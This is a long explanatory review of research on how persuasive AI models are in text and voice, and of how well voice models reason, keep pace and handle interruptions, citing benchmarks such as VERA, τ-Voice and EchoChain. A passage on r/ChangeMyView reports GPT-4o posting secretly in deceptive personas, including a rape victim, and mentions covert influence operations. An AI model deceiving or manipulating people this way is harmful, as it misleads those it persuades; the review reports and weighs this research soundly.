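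*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a persuader in both speech and text. The 24 people in the audio group changed their minds significantly more than people who had discussed an unrelated topic (p = 0.002). But they also saw a transcript, so they may have read the arguments as well as heard them, and audio clips were limited to 30 seconds. The standard text group had 32 people. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a difference between speech and text of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

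*Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed what business students said in 957 debates, 458 spoken and 499 typed, against an AI that always took the opposing side. When students spoke, they used roughly twice as many words as when they typed, about 263 more per debate, and covered a wider range of ideas even after an adjustment for length. In a debate about Netflix's strategy, one student typed three arguments and then kept refining them, while another, who spoke, went on to propose AI-generated content, lower production costs and pilot tests.

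The students chose whether to speak or type, and they may have chosen to speak when they had more to say. Jain and Wang reduced this problem by comparing the same students across both formats, which 92% had used. Their study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, but it suggests how speech could make persuasion harder. A listener who talks twice as much leaves the persuader less time and may raise more objections.

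The closest thing to a direct comparison of voice and text is a shopping study, *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*. In it, 212 people received a camera recommendation from an agent that used text, a standard synthetic voice, or a voice whose intonation fitted what the listener already knew. The voice with fitted intonation was more persuasive than text. Earlier comparisons had given mixed results, perhaps because the quality of synthetic speech varied.

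As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to argue about politics with the same model by voice or by text. Such an experiment would need a third group whose written replies were as short as the spoken ones, to separate the effect of the medium from that of length. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rapport and the speaker's standing may matter more in speech or face to face, which could favour human persuaders. But they also cite recent studies in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and attentive listening during video calls did not increase persuasion.

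### From opinion to action

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare. Its two studies collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. After a text conversation of about seven minutes, anyone who wanted to sign had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. In the first study, people whom a model had urged to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so than people who had a neutral chat. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

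Models can evidently move people to act, but the approaches that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The first study compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. If people signed mainly because their opinions had changed, the approaches that raised support for a petition most should also have raised signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed detectably from zero.

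These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. With so few versions to compare, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.55 in the first study and 0.8 in the second. Each version's effect was also an estimate, and errors in the estimates would make any real relationship look weaker.

The comparison of strategies is more convincing because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first study, telling the model to give facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second study, giving facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points,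 and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

One explanation is that opinions and actions change in different people. If Anna is collecting signatures for free buses, an opponent whose agreement rises from 20 to 40 has changed their mind considerably but still won't sign. A supporter who starts at 95 may sign as soon as Anna asks, even though their agreement can hardly rise. In an exploratory analysis, the petition studies found that opinions changed most among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose most among those who did.

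A ranking of models or instructions by persuasive effect may therefore be wrong for a campaign that needs signatures. AI's lead over people did carry over to donations in the experiment with professional canvassers, though at most £1 was at stake. It may be harder to persuade people to take actions that require more effort. When participants in the first petition study could raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, persuasion added only 2.3 clicks, and this gain was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

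### From the experiment to daily life

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Persuasion experiments remove the difficulty of getting attention, because participants have agreed to take part, usually for pay. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A chatbot needs hardly any paid labour, so most of its cost probably comes from getting people to listen.

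Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no effects of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. Tadepalli also cites five covert influence operations described in OpenAI's first report on the subject. None gained a real audience, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

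A simple formula shows why the low reply rate matters so much:

average shift among everyone contacted = share who reply × average shift among those who reply

If 1.7% of the voters reply and the chatbot moves them by 12.9 points, as AI did in the text experiments, the average shift across all the voters is 0.22 points. A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the average to 0.44 points, while getting a fifth of the voters to reply would raise it to 2.6 with the original chatbot.

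The same arithmetic weakens Tadepalli's argument from the election results. A shift of 0.22 points would be too small to detect when the polling error is four points, so the results are compatible with chatbots strongly persuading the few people who talked to them. Most of the evidence also concerns ads and social media posts, which are static messages even when a model writes them. The experiments found that conversation could be considerably more persuasive than static messages.

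Tadepalli reports that 10% to 20% of the voters who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, and considers this far from powerful. But an hour is more than four times the length of the median conversation in the experiments with expert persuaders. Even if much of that hour passed between messages, the campaign's main difficulty seems to have been getting a first reply. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* could leave after two turns without losing pay, but stayed for seven on average.

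Tadepalli also suspects that people who volunteer for these experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. A result from Hackenburg and colleagues fits this suspicion. Among persuadees who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Since nearly half of the opponents who talked to AI changed sides within a quarter of an hour, many of them probably had no firm view to begin with.

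*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, gives more weight to the lack of visible influence than to the experiments. Linch places current models somewhere between the median person and the median professional. This judgement covers a much broader ability than the experiments measure, because Linch defines persuasion to include capturing attention, building relationships and influencing large audiences.

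Linch also gives a reason to think experiments understate what models can do. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers from Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post in the forum, its accounts reached the 98th percentile for changing minds.

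The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because contractors judged the quality of arguments in the first test and forum users reported changes of mind in the second. The live test also involved deception, with one account posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Few ethics boards would approve this, so ordinary experiments may underestimate what a dishonest operator could achieve. But the Reddit result doesn't refute the argument about attention, because people on that forum had asked to hear opposing views.

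A better reply to that argument is that some AI systems already have people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, opinions shifted by 3.7 points even when the model had no side to argue. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people chose a sponsored book when an AI tried to persuade them, compared with 22% in the least effective condition and 20% expected by chance. They were participants in an experiment, but people who ask a shopping assistant what to buy have also chosen to listen.

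The shortage of attention therefore limits a campaign that texts strangers more than it limits the developer of a popular assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern, that developers could influence public debates by choosing which positions their models argue for. How much influence this would give them is uncertain, because the effect of a single conversation had mostly faded ten months later and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain it or make people more wary.

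### What a persuasion score measures

How much the lack of visible influence counts against the models depends on whether persuasion includes getting people to listen, a skill that canvassers need but the experiments leave out. If persuasion means only changing the mind of someone who is already listening, a 1.7% reply rate is no evidence that a model lacks the ability. A persuasive effect from these experiments is best read in this narrower sense, as the change a model can produce in a willing reader's stated opinion during one text conversation.

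To measure the broader ability, researchers would need to have models and human canvassers approach similar people who had not agreed to a conversation, then average the change over everyone approached, including those who never replied. This could reverse the ranking. A canvasser who got 10% of people to talk and moved them by 5 points would average 0.5 points per person approached, compared with about 0.22 for a chatbot that moved 1.7% of people by 12.9 points.

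## Speed: answering aloud without time to think

A canvasser on the phone has a second or two to answer an objection before the silence becomes awkward. Answering well in that time is a different skill from producing words quickly, at which models easily beat people. When Ben asks Anna for one city where free buses reduced car traffic, she has to recall an example, check that it fits the question, and consider whether Ben could attribute the fall in traffic to something else. If she skips those steps, she may give a bad answer however fast she talks.

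Models face a similar choice, because reasoning takes time. A language model generates text one token after another, and its reasoning comes before its answer, so the listener's wait is roughly:

latency = time to take in the question + (tokens of reasoning / tokens generated per second) + time to start the audio

If a model generates 100 tokens a second and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it speaks, the listener waits at least ten seconds. To start replying within a second, it must keep its reasoning under 100 tokens, or about 75 words. Faster hardware or terser reasoning would shorten the wait, but on any given system, the listener waits longer when the model reasons more before its first word.

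Speaking also makes mistakes harder to take back. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) compare written reasoning to drafting and speech to a live performance. A model that starts talking at once commits itself to its first idea, without the chance to reason in text and abandon a wrong approach before anyone sees it.

### How voice systems work

The oldest design is a cascade, which chains three models. One transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third reads the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. A cascade can use any text model, including one that reasons, but each step adds delay and the transcript loses the speaker's tone. If the user answers with a long, doubtful "yes", the language model may receive only the word.

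A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces audio directly, so it can pick up doubt in a speaker's voice and usually replies sooner. Many of these models still work in turns. In OpenAI's earlier systems, a small separate model had to guess when the user had finished, and the main model couldn't start until that model decided they had. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that an early guess cut the user off and a late one delayed the reply.

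GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex and does not use the separate detector. Its fast voice model handles the conversation and passes hard questions to a slower reasoning model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. The voice model can keep talking until the result comes back.

### VERA: the same problems in text and speech

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark, VERA, to measure how much reasoning ability is lost when people talk to a model instead of typing. They started with about 22,000 questions from five text benchmarks. A language model removed questions that needed a diagram or contained too much information to remember from hearing it, then rewrote the rest for speech, turning symbols and numbers into words. Another model checked that the rewritten questions still required the same reasoning. A synthetic voice read out the 2,931 questions that remained.

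The table shows three OpenAI models from the study. GPT-5, run here at its low reasoning setting, reasons before it answers, while GPT-4o does not. GPT-realtime is a speech-to-speech model. All the results are from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current voice models can do.

| Questions | GPT-5, text | GPT-4o, text | GPT-realtime, voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 74.8% | 10.4% | 6.1% |
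| Hard web searches | 12.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.2% | 21.7% | 13.0% |
| Long documents | 80.8% | 12.2% | 9.3% |
| Short factual questions | 48.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Average | 51.7% | 16.5% | 11.3% |
| Seconds to first response | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Lin and colleagues report that GPT-realtime scored an average of 40.4 percentage points below GPT-5. The gap was about 21 points on short factual questions and 69 on mathematics. One reason it is wider in mathematics is that errors accumulate over a chain of steps. For example, if a careful model got each step right 95% of the time and a hasty one 80%, they would be 15 points apart on a one-step problem. On a five-step problem, the careful model would succeed 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and the hasty one 33% (0.8⁵), a gap of 44 points. A model that can check its work before answering may also catch an early mistake, which would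 widen the gap further.

VERA supports this explanation only loosely because it doesn't count the steps in each question. The web-search questions need many steps, but the gap on them was under 12 points because GPT-5 failed most of them too.

GPT-4o's scores suggest that hearing was a small part of the problem. GPT-5 outscored GPT-realtime by 40 points, but it also outscored GPT-4o by about 35, and both of those models worked from text. The remaining five points separate GPT-4o from GPT-realtime, and some of that difference may come from the text models' ability to search the web. GPT-realtime scored only 9.3% on the long-document questions, even though the voice models received the documents as text. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o and better in ways other than reasoning.

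Lin and colleagues also argue that extra thinking time would not close the gap without a new kind of design, but their evidence for this is thinner. They tested an open model, Audio Flamingo 3, whose thinking mode raised its delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds and lowered its accuracy from 1.7% to 1.5%. A model that gets almost everything wrong may be too weak to benefit from more time.

They also built a cascade in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model put the results into spoken form. It scored 59.1% in mathematics, nearly ten times GPT-realtime's score. On the long documents it scored 0.2%, largely because those questions require exact wording and the faster model rephrased GPT-5's answers. The cascade took 10.5 seconds to start speaking, almost all of it spent on transcription. The low score and the delay look more like faults in one early system than limits on voice systems in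 general.

### τ-Voice: thinking or hearing?

VERA consists of isolated questions, while *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whole phone calls in which a voice system acts as a customer-service agent for a simulated caller. Its 278 tasks include exchanging a purchase and changing a flight, and the agent succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the right state. Text models can attempt the same tasks by chat.

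With clean audio, the caller has an American accent and never interrupts. In the realistic version, callers have varied accents and may interrupt, say "mm-hm" or speak to someone else in the room. There is also background noise, and parts of the audio drop out. Each row of the table gives the best result from three voice systems, all released between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Best voice system, clean | Best voice system, realistic |
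|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 54% | 51% | 38% |
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 71% | 45% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 48% | 40% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 58% | 40% |

GPT-4.1 does not reason before answering, and the best voice system nearly matched it when the audio was clean. Overall, scores fell 47 points from GPT-5 to realistic voice calls, and 31 of those points separate GPT-5 from GPT-4.1, both text models. Moving from text to clean speech accounts for another three points, and realistic conditions account for the remaining 13. This fits the view that a lack of reasoning hurt the voice systems more than mishearing did.

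On the retail tasks, by contrast, reasoning added little, and GPT-4.1 was only five points behind GPT-5. But realistic conditions lowered the best voice system's score by 26 points. Retail calls depend on names, email addresses and order numbers, and an agent that mishears a caller's name may be unable to confirm the caller's identity or help any further.

Trouble hearing caused only part of the drop in scores under realistic conditions. When Ray and colleagues added the difficulties one at a time to the retail tasks, accents lowered the average score by ten points, interruptions and other turn-taking problems by seven, and noise by four.

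The researchers also had two people look for the first serious error in 91 failed calls. Among tasks that voice systems tended to fail even with clean audio, the agent's first serious error was logical in 13 calls and a transcription error in 10. Among tasks they failed only in realistic conditions, there were 16 of each. The counts for tasks that were hard even with clean audio probably understate the importance of reasoning, because the researchers included such a task only if GPT-4.1 had passed it in text. This left out any task that GPT-5 passed and GPT-4.1 failed, where reasoning may have made the difference. The counts may also overstate the importance of reasoning. Ray argues in *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* that accents and noise also cause logical errors later in a call, so some of the logical errors may have resulted from misheard speech.

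The evidence therefore supports the view for telecom tasks and competition mathematics, but not for retail calls. Even for telecom and mathematics, comparing different models can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of their other differences. Varying how much a single voice model reasons is more informative.

### Voice models that reason

Several voice models released in 2026 make this possible because they have more than one reasoning setting. *𝜏-voice*, a later account by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best voice score rose 29 points in about two months, to 67% in April 2026. Sierra credits the rise to an xAI model that reasons explicitly.

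The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* as of mid-November 2026. Big Bench Audio is a set of spoken reasoning questions.

| Model and reasoning setting | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice | Seconds to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 71.8% | 30.8% | 1.12 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 96.6% | 39.8% | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, standard | 91.7% | 30.1% | 1.18 |
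| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 97.7% | 68.6% | 1.35 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 0.81 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra, medium | 90.1% | 74.5% | 1.34 |
| Phonic 1, high | 98.9% | 79.9% | 0.61 |

Extended thinking more than doubled Gemini's score on τ-Voice, which is the best evidence here that a lack of reasoning had been limiting voice models' performance. Reasoning helped GPT-Realtime-2 less, adding only nine points on the same test.

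The extra reasoning seems to have added surprisingly little to Gemini's delay, less than a fifth of a second. Reasoning had slowed GPT-Realtime-2 more clearly in May, when *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gave its delay as 1.12 seconds at minimal effort and 2.33 at high effort. By November, the leaderboard showed almost no difference.

Some of this improvement is surely real, but the measure can miss a delay. Timing stops at the first sound, so a model that says "let me check that" counts as having responded even if the answer takes another ten seconds. Artificial Analysis also times the models on Big Bench Audio, but they may reason for longer in a complicated customer-service call.

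### Whether the gap has closed

On τ-Voice, the best voice score has risen from 38% to 79.9%, close to the 85% that text models reached. The gap has narrowed a lot, but these figures don't show that it has closed, partly because the text score comes from models that are now about a year old, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The test has also changed, and by late November Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of the leaderboard, labelled it τ-Voice 2.0. The xAI model that scored 67% in Sierra's account seems to be listed there under a shorter name, with 52.1%. If the new version is harder, current voice models may be closer to text models than the percentages suggest. The Chinese edition also discloses that GPT-Live-1 ran with extra instructions and a different caller setting from the other models, so its exact rank means little.

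Nobody appears to have published VERA results for these newer systems. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's own testing on GPQA and BrowseComp, the sources of VERA's science and web questions. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, GPT-Live-1 at high effort scored 84.2% on GPQA and 75.2% on BrowseComp, compared with 45.3% and 0.7% for ChatGPT's previous voice mode.

The previous voice mode was easy to beat because it dated from the time of GPT-4o (Willison, 2026). Still, the new mode's score of 75.2% on difficult web searches shows that a person can now get well-reasoned answers by voice. OpenAI did not publish how long the answers took, and response time matters more in a debate than in most conversations.

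### Reasoning without a silence

One way developers hide the time that reasoning takes is to have the model start before the user has finished the question. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes a speech model that does this, then checks and corrects its work. On school mathematics problems read aloud by a synthetic voice, it was 11 percentage points more accurate than a comparable model without the checking, at a similar latency.

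A model can also talk while it reasons. The system in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) fills the silence with remarks about its progress and stops them once the answer is ready, to avoid adding delay. It was about as accurate as a model that finished reasoning before it spoke.

*AURAL* (2026) shortens reasoning by replacing written steps with a compressed internal form. This sped up reasoning by a factor of about 31 and cut the wait for the first word of the answer by a factor of about 12. If nothing else changed, reasoning must have accounted for about 95% of the original wait.

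Talking while reasoning is promising because models can generate text much faster than they need to speak it. At 205 words a minute, a typical pace in conversation, a 20-word sentence takes almost six seconds to say. A model that generates 100 tokens a second could write nearly 600 tokens of reasoning in that time. The first sentence is difficult because the model has to choose it before most of the reasoning is done.

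### Two seconds in a debate

In a debate with formal speeches, a model can prepare its reply while its opponent is speaking. While Ben speaks for seven minutes, the model can transcribe him, look up his evidence and draft a reply, and only his last few sentences arrive too late for much thought. A benchmark of long alternating speeches would therefore do little to test speed, even if the models had to start talking the moment their opponent stopped.

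Cross-examination is harder because the end of a question can change what counts as an answer. When Ben asks for a city where traffic fell, he may add that the city must not have raised parking charges in the same year. A model that had started reasoning early would then have to discard its first example and find another within a second or two.

Stalling is also riskier in a debate than in customer service. A customer doesn't mind hearing "let me check that", but if Anna said it, Ben could tell the judges that she has no example and move on. If a model said it was comparing traffic figures from two cities, that might help Ben too, because he would know where to attack before hearing the argument. And if it began with "Yes, several cities have seen that" while a slower model searched for an example, it might not be able to support the claim.

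A voice model can hand the question to a stronger model, but this works only if the stronger model is quick. Uberti and Malkani write that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". Claude Fable 5.2 takes more than four minutes to produce its first token, which would be far too long in a debate, so the model that reasons best in text may not be the best one for a voice model to use.

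Preparation could make up for some of this. OpenAI's engineers already load the conversation into the slower model before anyone asks it a question. A debate system could also have the slower model draft answers to the most likely questions, so that the voice model only had to pick one. This would probably work well against predictable opponents, as Project Debater's list of expected claims did when opponents made those claims. To test reasoning under time pressure, a benchmark would need questions that follow from what the debater has just said, because nobody can prepare answers to those.

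A debate benchmark would also need to measure the delay between the end of a question and the first sentence that answers it, and score that delay together with whether the answer is correct. Listeners' votes would be a poor substitute. In Artificial Analysis' blind comparisons of live calls, people preferred the standard version of Gemini 3.8 Live to the extended-thinking version, although the standard version scored less than half as high on τ-Voice. The two versions were rated 1074 and 966, which means people would choose the standard version about 65% of the time. The standard version also completed slightly more of the everyday tasks in those calls, 93.2% compared with 89.1%.

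## Interruption: yielding, resuming and changing course

An opponent can also stop a debater from finishing an answer. Handling interruptions takes four abilities: noticing them, yielding or holding the turn, revising what one was about to say, and interrupting the opponent at the right moment.

Researchers mostly test yielding, resuming and changing course separately. Voice models now do well at noticing an interruption and stopping for it. They have done much worse at changing course afterwards, and worst at interrupting on purpose, although the evidence on those two abilities comes mostly from models about a year old.

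### Noticing an interruption

Many developers use Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays speech to a model and records when the model talks. Its main measure is the turn-over rate:

turn-over rate = test items in which the model takes the turn / all test items

The rate should be high when the user has interrupted or finished speaking and low when the user has only paused. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used 200 interruption items and 353 pause items from the original version.

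A high turn-over rate after interruptions is hard to interpret without the rate for pauses, because a model that began talking at every silence would take the turn after every interruption but also talk through every pause. Moshi, an open full-duplex model, comes close to this. In published results that Chen and colleagues reproduce, it took the turn after every interruption and in 98.5% of the synthetic pause items. A judge model gave Moshi's replies to interruptions an average of 0.8 out of 5 for relevance.

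A much stronger model can have the same fault. *D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for converting a turn-based voice model into a full-duplex one, which takes in sound in short chunks and can start or stop speaking at each one. With 80-millisecond chunks, a version built on the open model Qwen3-Omni took the turn after 99.5% of interruptions, and its replies scored 4.56 out of 5 for quality. But it passed only 21.3% of the pause tests; in the rest, it started talking when the user had merely paused.

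| System | Took the turn after an interruption | Stayed quiet in a synthetic pause | Seconds to reply after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2 on Qwen3-Omni, 80 ms chunks | 99.5% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| D2 on Qwen3-Omni, 1,040 ms chunks | 99.5% | 61.6% | 1.30 |
| D2 on LLaMA-Omni 2, 100 ms chunks | 99.5% | 74.5% | 0.62 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 94.5% | 91.2% | 1.89 |
| GPT-Realtime | 97% | 99% | 1.50 |

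The GPT-Realtime figures come from Chen and colleagues, and the rest from Chang and colleagues.

The Qwen3-Omni version was better at waiting through pauses with longer chunks, probably because it had fewer chances to start speaking too early. A model that decides whether to speak every 80 milliseconds has about 12 such chances in a one-second pause, while a model that decides about once a second has only one. Longer chunks also made the delay more than three times as long. Chunk length can't be the whole explanation, because the same method applied to LLaMA-Omni 2 produced a model that was fairly good at waiting even with short chunks, although its replies were worse, at 3.33 out of 5.

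Talking through pauses would be a serious fault in cross-examination, because the model might answer Ben's question about traffic before he had added his condition about parking charges.

The newest commercial systems seem to have largely solved this part of the problem. Artificial Analysis, which runs a subset of Full-Duplex-Bench on 37 voice models, gives StepAudio 3 Realtime 98.9% and a version of GPT-Live-1 97.3%. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to rank the best systems, though the test can still identify a poor one.

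### Yielding or holding the turn

To finish an argument, a speaker has to keep talking through backchannels such as "mm-hm". But as Jiang and colleagues point out, an interruption can't be distinguished from a backchannel when it begins. A system that reacts at once will therefore make mistakes, and waiting for more evidence will slow it down.

Their comparison of 14 turn-taking systems shows how large this trade-off is. One of OpenAI's detectors, which relies on sound and silence alone, caught 99% of interruptions with a median delay of 184 milliseconds, but it reacted to 46% of the backchannels and noises it should have ignored. The best system overall, VAP, predicts who will speak next. It caught 94.5% of interruptions and reacted to only 10.7% of the other sounds, but it took 994 milliseconds. That delay may be acceptable even in an argument, because the people in the recordings kept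 talking for a median of 1.48 seconds after someone successfully interrupted them.

Every system that Jiang and colleagues scored on interruptions raised false alarms less often in argumentative conversations than in casual ones. But ten minutes of argument contained about 31 backchannels, and at the error rates for argumentative conversation, OpenAI's detector would treat about 12 of them as interruptions and VAP about three.

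These results apply to detectors, not to models taking part in an argument. Jiang and colleagues did not score full-duplex models on interruptions, because they couldn't guarantee that a model would be talking when the recorded interruption arrived. They also combined cooperative and competitive interruptions into one category and left out failed attempts to take the turn, which are the kind that occur when a debater refuses to give way.

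Full-duplex models also have difficulty with sounds they should ignore. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to interruptions, backchannels, side conversations and background speech while they are talking. GPT-4o Realtime responded to 78% of interruptions, but also to 91% of side conversations and 93% of background speech. Gemini Live ignored the side conversations but responded to only 33% of interruptions, and more often went back to what it had been saying. In a debate with an audience, GPT-4o Realtime would keep answering the spectators, while Gemini Live would often ignore its opponent.

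The HumDial challenge, a 2026 competition for voice systems, scored both how they handle interruptions and how well they avoid distractions. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that actors recorded more than 100 hours of scripted conversation in Chinese and English. In the interruption scenarios, the user asks a follow-up question, disagrees, asks for a repetition, changes the subject or tells the model to stop. In the rejection scenarios, the model must not be distracted by a backchannel, a pause, another person's voice or a remark addressed to someone else.

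Gemini 2.5 scored 79.8 out of 100 on interruption but only 36.5 on rejection. The winning team's system scored 79.3 on interruption and 72.2 on rejection with almost the same delay, so a system can react to interruptions without reacting to everything. The winning system used a separate component to decide when to speak, whereas Gemini relied on voice activity detection.

HumDial's scenario in which the user disagrees is the closest to debate, but only in subject matter. The model should promptly correct or adjust its response, and an interruption counts as handled only if the model responds to it. A debater might reasonably say "let me finish this point" and continue, but a model that did so would probably fail the test.

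### Changing course

Responding well after an interruption is harder than yielding to it. In an example from *IHBench* (2026), a voice agent is explaining which documents an insurance claim needs when the caller cuts in to say that an address given earlier was for work, not home. The agent has to stop, recognise the correction, use it, and resume at the right step without repeating what the caller has already heard.

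Avoiding repetition is harder than it sounds, because a model can generate speech faster than it plays it. When the user cuts in, the model may already have produced sentences that nobody has heard. *PACE* (2026) describes a test of whether a model continues from the last thing the user heard. Every system tested took the turn after every interruption, so the turn-over rate could not distinguish between them. In a debate, a model that lost track of where its playback stopped might refer back to evidence that the judges never heard.

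A fluent reply can hide such errors. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation* recommends measuring the quality of the spoken interaction separately from that of the content, because either can be poor when the other is good. Changing course requires both to be good, and EchoChain is the most detailed test of this ability.

### EchoChain

*EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four voice models on 200 conversations about everyday tasks, such as planning meals or practising for an interview. One language model planned each conversation, and another wrote the user's lines, including a short interruption. A synthetic voice cloned from an actor read the lines aloud.

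The first exchange ran without interruption to establish the context. After that, software waited for the voice model to start speaking and played the interruption after a fixed delay. Every model therefore received the new information at about the same point in its reply. Human reviewers wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and applied it without knowing which model had given which reply. A model passed only if it met every criterion.

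Modi and colleagues sort the failures caused by interruptions into three types.

In *contextual inertia*, the model may acknowledge the new information but fails to apply it properly. One user asked which pairing was better, barbecue crisps with ginger beer or beef jerky with iced tea, then interrupted to rule out caffeine. Grok Voice Agent said that the tea contained caffeine, but still recommended the jerky and tea and described the pairing as caffeine-free.

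In *interruption amnesia*, a model fails to follow an earlier instruction after being interrupted. In one example, a user preparing for a meeting had asked for every deadline in both Pacific and Eastern time, and earlier replies had done so. The user then interrupted again to change the order of the projects and move a deadline. Gemini Live made both changes but gave one of the other deadlines in Pacific time only.

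In *objective displacement*, the model answers the interruption and abandons the original request. For example, a user asked where to pause and which word to stress in a sales slogan, then interrupted to ask for a follow-up sentence as well. Gemini Live supplied the sentence but left out the advice on delivery.

| Model | Conversations passed | Criteria met | Contextual inertia | Interruption amnesia | Objective displacement | Other failures |
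|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 48.5% | 85.5% | 42 | 39 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-realtime (August 2025) | 45.0% | 81.1% | 29 | 45 | 35 | 1 |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 26.5% | 78.1% | 73 | 53 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 16.5% | 64.8% | 38 | 65 | 64 | 0 |

Every model failed more than half of the conversations, but in different ways. Nova Sonic 2 mostly kept to the original task but often misapplied the new information. Gemini Live more often lost earlier instructions or dropped the task. A single pass rate would not show this difference, which matters for improving the models.

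The pass rates look low partly because the marking is strict. The three sample conversations in the paper have five criteria each. If a model met each criterion 85.5% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would meet all five in only about 46% of conversations. In the snack conversation, Nova Sonic 2 avoided caffeine by keeping the jerky and replacing the tea with sparkling water, but it still failed because the user had also asked for something crunchy and for one of the two original pairings. But the marking isn't always strict enough. Reviewers passed Gemini Live on one deadline even though, in the transcript, it converted 10 AM Pacific time to 1 AM Eastern instead of 1 PM.

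The 200 conversations were also selected for likely failures. A classifier first looked for failures in conversations with one randomly chosen model, and only the conversations it flagged went on to the reviewers and the other three models. Readers can therefore use the scores to compare the models, but the scores probably understate how often each model copes with an ordinary interruption.

To test whether the interruptions caused the failures, Modi and colleagues took 48 conversations and supplied the same new information after the model had finished its reply. Failures across the four models fell by 40%, from 92 to 55, which is good evidence that being interrupted makes the task harder. But the models still failed 55 times without being interrupted, so they also had trouble following the changed request itself. This fits the earlier evidence that voice models of this generation reasoned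 worse than text models.

Some of the drop could also be due to chance. Conversations were included in the benchmark because a model had seemed to fail them, and a second attempt might have gone better even with the same interruption. Running the interrupted version twice would show how much of the drop remains after accounting for this.

The researchers work at Labelbox, a data company that serves AI developers and so benefits when a test reveals a weakness those developers might pay to fix. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss the results. The reviewers didn't know which model they were marking, which gives some protection against bias.

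The age of the scores is a greater concern. Labelbox's *EchoChain* leaderboard dates from 10 March 2026, and no later results appear to be public. All four models are older than GPT-Live and the voice models with extended reasoning that improved so much on customer-service calls. Those newer systems may well pass half of the conversations.

### Interrupting on purpose

If a debater waits until their next turn to point out a contradiction, the opponent may have built several more arguments on it by then. *INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether full-duplex models could interrupt, stay quiet or give a backchannel when told to. Its 912 test cases cover 29 situations. In some, the model is told to interrupt, as a debater would need to, if the user makes a false statement or contradicts something they said earlier.

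Gemini Live, the best of the six models, followed its instructions in 64.4% of all cases. It succeeded in 5.8% of the interruption cases, where the models' success rates ranged from 1.7% to 11.7%. It caught one of 24 contradictions in time and none of the 24 false statements.

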